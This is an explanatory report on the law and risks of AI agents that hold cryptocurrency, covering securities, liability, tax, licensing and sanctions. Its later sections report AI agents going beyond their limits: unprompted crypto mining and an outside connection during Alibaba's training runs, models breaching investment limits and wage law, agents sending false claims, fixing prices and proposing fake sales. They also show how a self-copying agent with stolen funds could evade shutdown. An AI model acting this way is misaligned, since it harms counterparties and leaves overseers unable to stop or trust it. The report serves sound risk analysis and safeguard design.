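In the United States, the main guidance is an interpretation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued on 17 March 2026. It divides cryptocurrency assets into digital commodities, collectibles, tools, payment stablecoins and digital securities. Only digital securities are securities in themselves, according to Akin Gump's *SEC and CFTC Issue Guidance on the Applicability of Federal Securities Laws*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Issues Interpretation Applying Federal Securities Laws to Crypto Assets* (2026) calls the guidance a first step while Congress worked on a broader law.

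A token outside that last group can still be sold as part of an investment contract, which is a security. A 1946 Supreme Court decision defines an investment contract as an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits expected from other people's efforts. Chapman and Cutler's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Interpretation on Crypto Assets* (2026) explains that whether a token is sold this way depends on the issuer's promises, not the token's technology.

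If an agent sells a joke token and promises nothing, the sale is unlikely to be an investment contract. If the agent writes that it will spend the proceeds on better trading software and that this will make the token more valuable, the sale looks much more like one. The operator would then have to register the offering with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. A language model can easily write such a promise without its operator noticing, so a person should check every post about the token before it is published.

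It's less clear when a token stops being subject to an investment contract. Davis Polk calls this the most prominent question the SEC left open. An operator who abandons a promised project can't assume that their legal duties end at the same time.

GOAT is a harder case because neither Ayrey nor Truth Terminal issued it. Protos argues that Ayrey still had legal duties, including truth in advertising, when the bot promoted financial products. The EU rule against profiting from an undisclosed interest (see the section on trading) could also apply to someone who approves an agent's posts about a token they own.

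The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation sets clearer conditions for issuing most tokens. Only a legal person, such as a company, may offer them to the public, so neither an agent nor an individual owner can do it in their own name. The company must normally write a white paper that describes the project, the token holders' rights and the risks, and send it to a national regulator before publishing it. Offers worth no more than €1 million over 12 months don't need a white paper, but the company must still make any advertising fair and clear. A token that works like a share falls under the EU's ordinary securities rules instead.

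Marino and Juels imagine an agent that, told only to increase its holdings, launches a pyramid scheme through a smart contract. They warn that the authorities might be unable to shut the contract down once it was running. The ElizaOS framework already includes an agent that creates memecoins and runs publicity campaigns for them. An owner can prevent such a scheme by blocking the agent's wallet from creating contracts without approval, which is easier than having a regulator stop it later.

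## Who is legally responsible for the agent and its money

A regulator that wanted to stop an agent's pyramid scheme would have to pursue a person or a company, because software isn't a legal person. It can't own property, owe a debt or pay a fine. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that an AI system couldn't be an inventor under patent law because an inventor must be a person. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting personhood to AI. The European Parliament suggested creating an "electronic person" status for advanced robots in 2017, but the EU never did.

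Responsibility therefore falls on the people and companies around the agent. The owner supplies the money, the operator runs the software, and other companies usually provide the model and the wallet. Someone who runs an agent with their own savings is both owner and operator, which makes most of the legal questions much simpler.

### Ownership of the wallet's contents

If a person puts $500 of their own money into an agent's wallet, the money remains theirs, and so normally does anything the agent earns with it. Having the wallet's private key doesn't make someone the owner of the funds, just as a thief who steals the key doesn't become their owner.

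English judges have treated cryptocurrency as property since at least 2019, and the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital asset can be property even if it fits neither of the law's traditional categories. Under new commercial rules adopted by most US states, a buyer who pays for a token, gains control of it and knows of no competing claim can generally keep it, even if the seller had stolen it. The EU leaves these property questions to its member states.

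When a customer deposits money with a company that runs an agent, the terms of service largely determine who owns it. The lender Celsius went bankrupt in 2022 with about $4.2 billion in interest-paying accounts. In January 2023, a New York bankruptcy judge ruled that the money belonged to Celsius because customers had accepted terms that transferred ownership, so they had to claim repayment alongside its other creditors. A customer of an agent service could be in the same position without noticing, since the app would still show a balance.

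It is less clear who owns gifts from strangers. An agent can't legally accept a gift, so tokens sent to its wallet probably belong to whoever controls the wallet, unless the giver meant them for someone else.

### Contracts made by software

American contract law had rules for automated dealing long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own law on electronic signatures. The model law defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if nobody knew about the terms, as shown in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the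 agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

The definition covers AI agents as well as simple ordering software, so the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that these agents can probably make binding deals for their users. It is less clear whether a deal binds the owner when the agent ignored the owner's instructions. Suppose an owner tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on data, and it agrees to pay $5,000. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, the law firm Gamma Law expects courts to be reluctant to cancel such agreements merely because no person reviewed them. A seller who knew about the $200 limit would have a much weaker case for enforcing the deal.

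Section 10(2) of the model law also lets an individual reverse a transaction if they make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent offered no way to prevent or correct it. An example is ordering 1,000 items instead of 10 from a sales bot with no confirmation step. The buyer must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The rule doesn't protect companies, and it doesn't clearly help an owner whose own agent makes the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) makes the rule sound broader than it is by presenting it as a way for customers to reverse a transaction if the provider's agent offered no means of preventing or correcting errors.

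English law reaches similar results through court decisions. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), the High Court accepted that an automated system could conclude insurance contracts. If an automated contract involved a mistake, English judges would probably look at *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault on the Quoine exchange had let B2C2's trading program sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but the court held that they were binding. It judged whether B2C2 had exploited a known mistake by what the programmer knew, because the program only followed fixed rules. That approach is harder to apply to a language model, since no programmer chose the price.

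Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) concludes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. An owner may therefore be bound by the agent's purchase while still arguing with a bank about whether the payment was properly authorised.

In the United States, the question of whether a bank or its customer is responsible for an agent's transfers is largely settled in the bank's favour. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that consumers who give an agent their login details are generally responsible for its transfers, even those that go beyond their instructions, until they tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission. The law firm considers disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents much less settled.

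### Liability for harm

Blaming the AI is a poor legal defence. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for giving a customer wrong information about refunds. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline compensate the customer. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

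The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks courts will probably ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised its conduct, PYMNTS reports. This prediction is based on older cases about employees and other human agents. The following comparison is also partly a prediction, because few courts have yet ruled on losses caused by agents with wallets.

| Party | Best argument for making them pay | Main obstacle |
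|---|---|---|
| Owner | They authorised the conduct or gave the agent too much freedom | They may have used the service with reasonable care |
| Operator | They broke a promise to the customer or left out basic safeguards | The terms of service may limit what they owe |
| Model developer | They marketed the model for a task at which it foreseeably failed | The victim usually has no contract with them and must show that the model caused the loss |
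| Wallet provider | They signed a payment that their own rules should have blocked | The request may have been valid and within the owner's limits |

Lawyers quoted in Sandmark's *AI Agents Can Move Money* divide liability between operator and developer in a similar way. One would hold the operator liable if a corrupted data feed caused the agent to malfunction, and the developer liable if it had sold the system for autonomous trading and the failure was foreseeable.

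Victims find it especially hard to recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. Many US states limit negligence and product claims to injury and damaged property. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it will probably do little for someone whose agent pays the wrong person. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not cover downloaded software at all.

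### A mistaken transfer of a customer's deposit

Suppose a customer deposits 10,000 USDC with a company that runs a shopping agent and asks the agent to buy 100 USDC of data. The agent gets the units wrong and sends the seller the whole deposit.

The first step is to ask the seller to return the extra 9,900 USDC. If the seller refuses, a court can order repayment under the law of unjust enrichment, which covers money paid by mistake. In 2021, Crypto.com accidentally sent an Australian customer about A$10.5 million instead of a A$100 refund. She bought a house with some of the money, and a court in Victoria ordered its sale the following year. But a recipient who has innocently spent the money may have a partial defence, and a lawsuit can't recover tokens that the agent sent to an address for which nobody has the key.

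If the seller disappears, the customer's best claim is against the operator, who accepted the deposit and could have capped each payment at, say, $200. The operator's terms may limit its liability to the fees paid, perhaps $20. American courts often enforce such limits, though usually not for gross negligence. British consumer law gives the customer more protection, because a business can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care, and a court can strike out an unfair limit on compensation. EU law also bans unfair terms in consumer contracts.

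The wallet provider would probably owe nothing if it followed the operator's rules. If the operator had set a $200 cap and the provider signed the payment anyway, the provider could be liable to the operator for breaking its promise. A claim against the model developer is even less likely to succeed, for the reasons in the table. Circle could freeze the tokens if a court ordered it to, but it has no general duty to correct other people's mistakes.

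A customer who pays by card can ask for a chargeback, but Forkast warns that there may be no way to resolve a dispute over an agent's stablecoin payment without better legal arrangements.

If the customer had run the agent with their own wallet, there would be no operator to sue. Lobstar Wilde's owner was in this position. He might have had a claim against the man who received the tokens, since the agent had planned a far smaller gift, but he was unlikely to recover much more than the roughly $40,000 the man sold them for.

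### Putting the agent in a company

An owner can set up a company to hold the wallet, sign contracts and pay tax. If the agent runs up debts, creditors can normally reach only the company's assets. An owner who puts $5,000 into a limited liability company usually risks only that $5,000. This protection doesn't cover the owner's fraud or negligence, and it can fail if the owner mixes the company's money with their own. Setting up a company also doesn't remove the need for a licence.

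If several people jointly own an agent without forming a company, each of them could face a claim that they are personally liable for its debts. In *CFTC v Ooki DAO*, a California federal court accepted that token holders who governed a trading service through online votes were an unincorporated association that the futures regulator could sue. In June 2023 it imposed a penalty of $643,542. In a separate case that year, another federal judge allowed customers of a related service to argue that its token holders were general partners, who are personally liable for all of a business's debts.

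A company doesn't make the agent a legal person either, because the company is the legal person and the agent is its tool. Wyoming allows some companies to describe themselves as managed by algorithm. Some legal scholars have argued that an agent could control an American company with no human owners, but courts haven't endorsed the idea. Many state laws also require a company to wind up if it has no members for 90 days. In the UK, every company needs at least one human director, who can't hand their legal duties over to software.

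### Tax

The agent's owner, or the owner's company, owes tax on the agent's income. The US Internal Revenue Service has treated cryptocurrency as property since 2014. If an agent earns 0.5 ETH for a job when ether costs $2,400, its owner has $1,200 of income that day. If the agent later sells the ether for $1,000, the owner also has a $200 capital loss. Swapping one token for another and paying gas in ether both count as sales, so an agent that makes ten swaps a day creates more than 3,650 taxable events a year.

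An owner can owe tax on gains that the agent has since lost. If an agent makes $20,000 from trading by 31 December and loses it all in January, an owner who pays 24% tax on short-term gains still owes $4,800 for the first year. If the owner has no other gains in the second year, they can deduct only $3,000 of the loss from that year's ordinary income and must carry the rest forward. The owner can set aside money for the tax by having the agent move part of each gain into a separate account.

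British tax law also counts a swap between tokens as a sale. Individuals usually pay capital gains tax on gains above £3,000 a year, and income tax on what an agent earns from services. EU countries set their own rates and exemptions.

Tax authorities increasingly get data on cryptocurrency transactions directly from exchanges and brokers. Exchanges and similar businesses began collecting data on customers' transactions for the UK and EU authorities in January 2026, and American brokers now report sales to the Internal Revenue Service. In 2025, Congress repealed a rule that would have extended the American reporting requirement to many decentralised exchanges, but the agent's owner still owes the tax on trades there. The Digital Asset PARITY Act, which would bring American tax rules for cryptocurrency closer to those for other financial assets, was still before a House committee in December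 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026).

### Running an agent for other people

An operator who handles other people's money may need a licence. The starting point in the United States is guidance from FinCEN (2013), the Treasury bureau responsible for rules against money laundering. It distinguishes three roles:

- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services.
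- An exchanger is in the business of exchanging virtual currency for money or for other virtual currency.
- An administrator is in the business of issuing a virtual currency and can redeem it.

Users of virtual currency don't have to register with FinCEN. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters if they accept virtual currency from one person and transmit it to another, or if they buy and sell it. Money transmitters must register, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious activity.

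An owner whose agent pays for data with the owner's USDC is a user. An operator that takes USDC from customers and has an agent pay their bills is probably a money transmitter. Selling the agent's own work for USDC doesn't make the operator a money transmitter, because the operator keeps the payment instead of passing it on.

Trading for oneself also generally doesn't make the trader a money transmitter. The 2013 guidance applied to exchangers who buy or sell virtual currency "for any reason", which worried ordinary investors, but in January 2014 FinCEN ruled that a company investing for its own account wasn't a money transmitter.

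In 2019, FinCEN explained how the distinction applies to wallets. A company that stores and transmits its customers' funds is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies wallet software or only adds a second signature to the customer's own isn't. A provider that holds one share of a split key and can't spend alone looks more like the company that adds a second signature, although FinCEN hasn't ruled on every such design. FinCEN also applies its test to automated services, so an operator can't avoid registration by having software transmit the funds.

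Most states also require their own licence, and running an unlicensed money transmitting business is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Under US law, an operator who chooses investments for customers may also need to register as an adviser, depending on the assets. Paid advice about shares or other securities generally falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state regulator, and paid advice about futures under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Publishing the same general commentary to everyone is usually exempt, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Lowe v SEC* (1985), but managing a particular customer's money is not. A company that arranges customers' trades in securities may be a broker.

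Tokens are harder to classify because Congress hasn't divided them between the two regulators. The Clarity Act would have given the CFTC the main authority over trading in digital commodities. It passed the House in July 2025, but a vote to begin Senate debate failed 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, short of the 60 votes it needed. For now, the regulators rely on their joint interpretation from March, which is easier to change than a statute. The interpretation names 18 assets as digital commodities, including bitcoin, ether and Solana's SOL, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026). The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026) reports that both regulators are also writing rules and granting exemptions, and that two House Democrats hope to pass a new version of the bill in 2027.

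The EU has a more complete system. Under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, a business needs authorisation to hold clients' tokens, exchange them, advise on them or manage portfolios that contain them. The last transitional permissions for existing businesses expired on 1 July 2026. In the UK, exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys must register with the Financial Conduct Authority under anti-money-laundering rules. A broader licensing system is due to start on 25 October 2027.

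### Where the checks apply

Whether anyone checks a payment depends on which businesses it passes through. Marino and Juels say the main places for control are the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, companies that hold customers' keys, and stablecoin issuers.

| Point on the payment's path | Who can stop the money | Usual legal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or selling cryptocurrency on a conventional exchange | The exchange | Customer's identity, sanctions lists and suspicious activity |
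| Wallet whose provider holds the keys | The provider | Mostly the same |
| Wallet that the owner controls | The owner, through the agent's spending rules | No identity check |
| Blockchain network | Nobody reliably, because another validator can include the payment | No identity check |
| Decentralised exchange | A website may block the user, but many contracts accept any wallet | Little or none in the contract |
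| Stablecoin contract | The issuer, by freezing tokens | Lawful orders and sanctions |

An agent that earns ether in its own wallet and spends it with suppliers who accept ether may never go through an identity check. When its owner exchanges the ether for dollars, the exchange will ask who the owner is and may ask where the money came from. In the EU, when a customer transfers more than €1,000 to or from their own private wallet, the exchange must also verify who controls that wallet.

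The owner's legal duties apply at every step. US sanctions can make a person liable for a prohibited payment even if they didn't know who the recipient was, and the UK has had a similar rule for civil penalties since 2022. If an agent pays $20 to an address on a sanctions list, the owner can't use the fact that the agent chose the supplier as a defence, though regulators consider the circumstances when they set a penalty. Software can easily check an address against published lists before signing a transaction, but it can't detect a sanctioned person who uses a new address.

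Agents can also avoid the controls. Marino and Juels mention exchanges that enforce identity checks poorly and mixers, which pool many people's funds to hide where they came from. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury couldn't sanction the unchangeable contracts of one mixer, Tornado Cash, because nobody owned them. The ruling didn't permit payments to sanctioned people. An owner whose agent uses a mixer may also struggle to explain to an exchange where the money came from.

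Stablecoins give the authorities more control. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, restricts who can issue them and requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with the main federal bank regulator's detailed rules for the issuers it supervises. Those rules generally require an issuer to redeem its stablecoins within two business days, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026).

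The rules on money laundering and sanctions are not yet in place. In April 2026, the Treasury proposed requiring stablecoin issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject prohibited transactions (Greenberg Traurig, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT, Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*). The proposed identity checks would generally cover only an issuer's direct customers (Morrison Foerster, *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*). An agent that receives USDC from a buyer would therefore not have to identify its owner to Circle, but Circle could still freeze the tokens. An owner whose tokens were frozen by mistake would have to identify themselves and prove where the money came from.

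### One agent with strangers' money

Suppose an operator advertises a trading agent online. Forty strangers send $5,000 each to one wallet, and the operator keeps 20% of any profit. The agent trades tokens and futures with the combined $200,000.

In the United States, shares in this pool are almost certainly securities, even though ether itself is a digital commodity. The arrangement fits the Supreme Court's 1946 test (see the previous section) because the investors rely on the operator and the agent for their profits. The operator must register the offering or qualify for an exemption. The usual exemption for publicly advertised offerings requires every buyer to be an accredited investor, which for individuals mostly means an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in assets apart from their home.

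Because the fund trades futures, it is also a commodity pool, and its operator must normally register with the CFTC. An exemption covers pools with no more than 15 participants and $400,000 in contributions, but this pool has 40 participants.

Suppose the agent loses $80,000. Investors who bought unregistered securities can generally demand their money back with interest if they sue within a year, and they wouldn't need to prove that the agent traded badly. The pool has only $120,000 left, so the operator would have to find at least $80,000 elsewhere. Setting up a company first might not help, since investors can also sue people who personally sold the securities or controlled the company.

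The operator could reduce these risks by leaving each customer's money in the customer's own wallet and giving the agent a key that the customer can cancel. This would avoid a shared pool and make the operator less likely to count as a money transmitter. But an operator who charges for trading on customers' behalf may still have to register as an adviser. In the EU, this service could count as portfolio management and require authorisation.

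The pooled version would probably be an alternative investment fund under EU law, and its manager would have to register or obtain authorisation, depending on the fund's size and the country. In the UK, it would probably be a collective investment scheme, a category that covers property of any kind if the investors don't have day-to-day control. Running one without authorisation is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, and the investors can usually recover their money.

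## Agents that seek money without being told to

An agent told only to make money has to work out how, and if it chooses fraud, its owner may be held responsible for something they never asked for. An agent with a different goal may also seek money, since money helps with almost anything. An agent that writes software could use it to rent faster computers, and one that promotes a charity could buy advertising. AI safety researchers call a goal instrumental when an agent pursues it as a step towards something else. Marino and Juels expect acquiring cryptocurrency to become a common instrumental goal.

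### What "grow this balance" rewards

Suppose an owner judges an agent by

score = final balance − starting balance.

A dollar raises this score by the same amount whether it comes from a satisfied customer or a fraud victim. Theft can even raise the score more than honest work, as exploiting the two flaws found in Anthropic's contract scan would have.

Subtracting penalties from the score helps only if they are likely enough. If a fraud brings in *G* and leads to a penalty of *F* with probability *q*, its expected score is

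*G* − *qF*.

If a fraud earns $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000, it is profitable on average only when the chance of a penalty is below 10%. A penalty that arrives after the owner has measured the balance doesn't affect the measured result.

Allen and colleagues point out that an agent asked to make money from a contract is left to decide which boundaries to obey, if any. Developers train their models to refuse theft and fraud, so the wording of the goal doesn't alone determine what an agent will do. But the owner is relying on that training for any limits the instruction left out.

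### Error, misuse and unintended goals

Marino and Juels distinguish three causes of harm, which call for different safeguards.

| Cause | Example | Safeguard most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Lobstar Wilde loses its memory and gives away all its tokens | A cap on each payment |
| Misuse | An intruder uses AIXBT's dashboard to take its ether | Better protection for the dashboard |
| A goal the owner didn't intend | An agent told to increase its holdings launches a pyramid scheme | A better-defined goal, testing, and limits on creating contracts |

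An unintended goal can come from a careless instruction, as in the pyramid scheme, or from the model's training. Rewriting the instruction fixes the problem only in the first case.

The blockchain record alone can't show whether an agent sought money on its own or was told to. If the owner had asked for a pyramid scheme, that would be misuse, but the transactions would look the same as if the agent had started the scheme itself. An investigator needs the agent's instructions and a log of what it did.

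### The Alibaba incident

The best-known case of an agent apparently seeking money unprompted comes from researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Their paper on a coding model called ROME, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn coins.

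The team first suspected a wrong setting or a break-in. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the times with their records of the agent's activity. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that it had started the steps that caused them. It had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside computer. It had not been told to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

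The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it to old warnings about instrumental goals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, claimed the model had decided money would help it finish its task. Commenters objected that the paper gives no such motive. The paper's account of the incident doesn't quote the model's reasoning, say how much cryptocurrency it mined or mention any attempt to spend it.

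It is even unclear which model was responsible. The paper attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning but describes it in a section about collecting training examples, many of which came from other models.

One commenter also quoted a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that describes a much milder event. According to the statement, a model investigating unusual processor use on a server simulated a miner to create something suspicious to investigate, inside an isolated test environment. This account is hard to reconcile with the repeated violations and outside connection reported in the paper, unless it covers only one episode. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions from Axios, according to *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

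The matching records are reasonable evidence that an agent started the activity, though no outsider has confirmed them. They are very weak evidence that it wanted money. Researchers could test for a motive by giving the same agent some tasks that money would help with and some that it wouldn't, then checking whether it mined only during the first kind.

### Tests of rule-breaking for profit

Simulated businesses provide better evidence, because researchers can set the goal, repeat the test and check every statement against the records. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 decisions about investments, market-making, financial advice, wages and online sales. The models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they took. When nobody requested or encouraged a violation, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. Some violations involved discrimination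 or private data, so the figures cover more than rule-breaking for profit.

Six of the eight models broke more rules when a user asked them to. However, no model exceeded the limit on investment size when a user openly asked it to, while two exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases when they had only a target return. The request may have drawn the models' attention to the limit.

In a longer test, each model made decisions over 30 periods, and its target became harder every ten periods. The later investment targets were impossible to meet within the limit, and the last wage target was below the legal minimum wage.

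| Periods | Investments above the limit | Wages below the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0% | 0% |
| 11–20 | 87.5% | 0% |
| 21–30 | 84.0% | 43.8% |

These are averages across all eight models. With a fixed target, no model broke either rule, so the harder targets caused the violations. GPT-5.4 exceeded the investment limit in all its later trades but never paid an illegal wage, which shows that obeying one rule is poor evidence that a model will obey another. The newest models weren't tested and may do better.

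Agents also deceive each other. Li, Acquisti and colleagues studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines (*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, 2026). In each year-long simulation, every agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day in fees. The researchers told the agents to run a profitable business and neither encouraged nor forbade dishonesty.

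The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. Most were false claims. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 18.5%. Checking a claim against the simulation's records can prove that it is false but not that the sender knew it was, so the 12.6% probably includes some honest mistakes.

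Agents can also cheat together. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee trade with six companies, each run by an agent. When two coffee roasters both had a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed selling goods back and forth at inflated prices. If each sells the other $100 of coffee for $1,000, both report $1,000 in revenue although neither is richer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also made the largest average profit in the main test, which had no revenue target, so an agent that refuses to cheat can still run a business well.

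These studies disagree on whether more capable models behave better. Li and colleagues found no link between a model's performance and its share of misaligned emails. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals, the strongest models generally had the fewest violations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had none that led to a fine, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. MiniMax lost about $2,280 per violation, so its breaches look more like mistakes than attempts to make money. A capable agent has a financial reason to avoid fines, but this may not make it honest when there is no fine for lying.

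An agent can also have a high violation count for harmless reasons. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents, many of the violations by Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 came from trading too little.

### What cryptocurrency adds

An agent with an ordinary bank account could lie to a supplier or fix prices. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency adds three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

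Autonomy here means that outsiders can't easily stop or undo what the agent does, which is close to the execution autonomy described in the first section. If an agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract on a blockchain, the contract can keep taking money from new victims after the owner switches the agent off.

Anonymity makes it hard to trace harmful transactions to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made them. An agent raising money for a harmful purpose through ordinary trading would look like any other trader.

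Because a smart contract runs automatically, it can guarantee payment to people who have no reason to trust the agent. An agent could offer a reward for stolen passwords, and a thief wouldn't need to know who was paying. But for many real-world jobs, someone still has to confirm that the work is done before the contract pays.

Marino and Juels acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They reply that agents can operate on a larger scale, make mistakes and adopt intermediate goals. The objection seems right about the methods, since human fraudsters already use contracts that nobody can remove. But an agent could now create such a contract without any person deciding to commit fraud.

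### Could anyone stop the agent?

Allen and colleagues warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody could shut down. A developer could build one deliberately, or an agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself to other computers. Their survey cites experiments in which models copied themselves on the same machine. Models could also do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers. They couldn't complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity checks, though more capable models may get further.

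The usual reply is that an agent still needs servers, a language model and an income, and that someone can cut off each of these. This is a good reply for most agents today. A hosting company can close an account, and a model provider can stop every copy that uses its service. Few agents seem to earn enough to cover their costs, judging by the tiny sales of most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue.

The need for income limits an agent much less if it steals. Stealing $100,000, the amount AIXBT lost, would cover costs of $5 a day for about 55 years, or about five and a half years if running its own model raised the agent's costs to $50 a day.

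An agent can avoid depending on a model provider by using a model whose files are public, such as ROME, which is fairly small. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and uses about 3 billion at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

Servers are harder to replace, though several networks rent out computers owned by many different people and accept cryptocurrency. Each owner can still switch off their own machine. If an agent has *n* copies and each independently has a probability *q* of being shut down before it can make another, the chance of losing all of them is

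*q*^*n*.

If ten copies each have an independent 50% chance of being stopped, the chance that all ten are stopped is about 0.1%. The copies aren't independent if they share a wallet or use one company's model through the same account, because emptying that wallet or closing that account could stop them all.

So the reply holds for an ordinary agent but would be weak against one with stolen money, its own model and many hosts. No documented agent has combined all three. The reply also doesn't apply to a harmful contract that an agent leaves behind, because the contract needs no server, model or income of its own, and its victims pay the gas fees.

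### Testing, stop functions and fraud detection

Marino and Juels want developers to test whether agents create fraudulent contracts or hide their transactions, and whether agents without a wallet can learn to use a blockchain. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes a similar check before agents make market decisions.

Whether these tests reveal misconduct depends on their design. All eight of Ling, Han and Wang's models would have passed a test that openly asked them to breach the investment limit, or one that stopped after ten periods. Testing GPT-6 Astra only with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have produced proposals for fake sales that were never carried out. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent commits fraud in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without fraud.

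A stop function lets a chosen address pause a contract. A well-designed one would block new deposits but still allow withdrawals. This would limit the damage from a pyramid scheme that an agent launched by mistake, as long as the agent didn't control the stop function. It wouldn't recover money that had already left the contract.

An agent can leave the stop function out of a contract, because the blockchain doesn't require one. The owner could set the wallet to reject any new contract without a stop function, but a criminal owner wouldn't. Stop functions are therefore useful against errors and unintended goals, but much less useful against deliberate misuse. Customers also have to trust whoever can pause the contract.

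Marino and Juels also suggest adapting existing fraud detection to look for signs of agents. Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are fraudulent, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. An exchange could use these warnings to choose accounts for review, but shouldn't automatically freeze the flagged accounts.

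Looking for fraud is probably more useful than looking for agents, since a pyramid scheme harms its victims whether a person or an agent runs it. Detection may also come late, because an agent's behavior can change with little warning. In the test with rising targets, most models obeyed the investment limit until the target changed, then immediately began breaking it in at least 90% of trades.

Operators can more easily notice a problem early than outsiders can, because they see the agent's instructions and tool use as well as its payments. Alibaba's researchers traced the mining by comparing firewall alerts with the agent's logs, which an outsider watching the blockchain couldn't have done.
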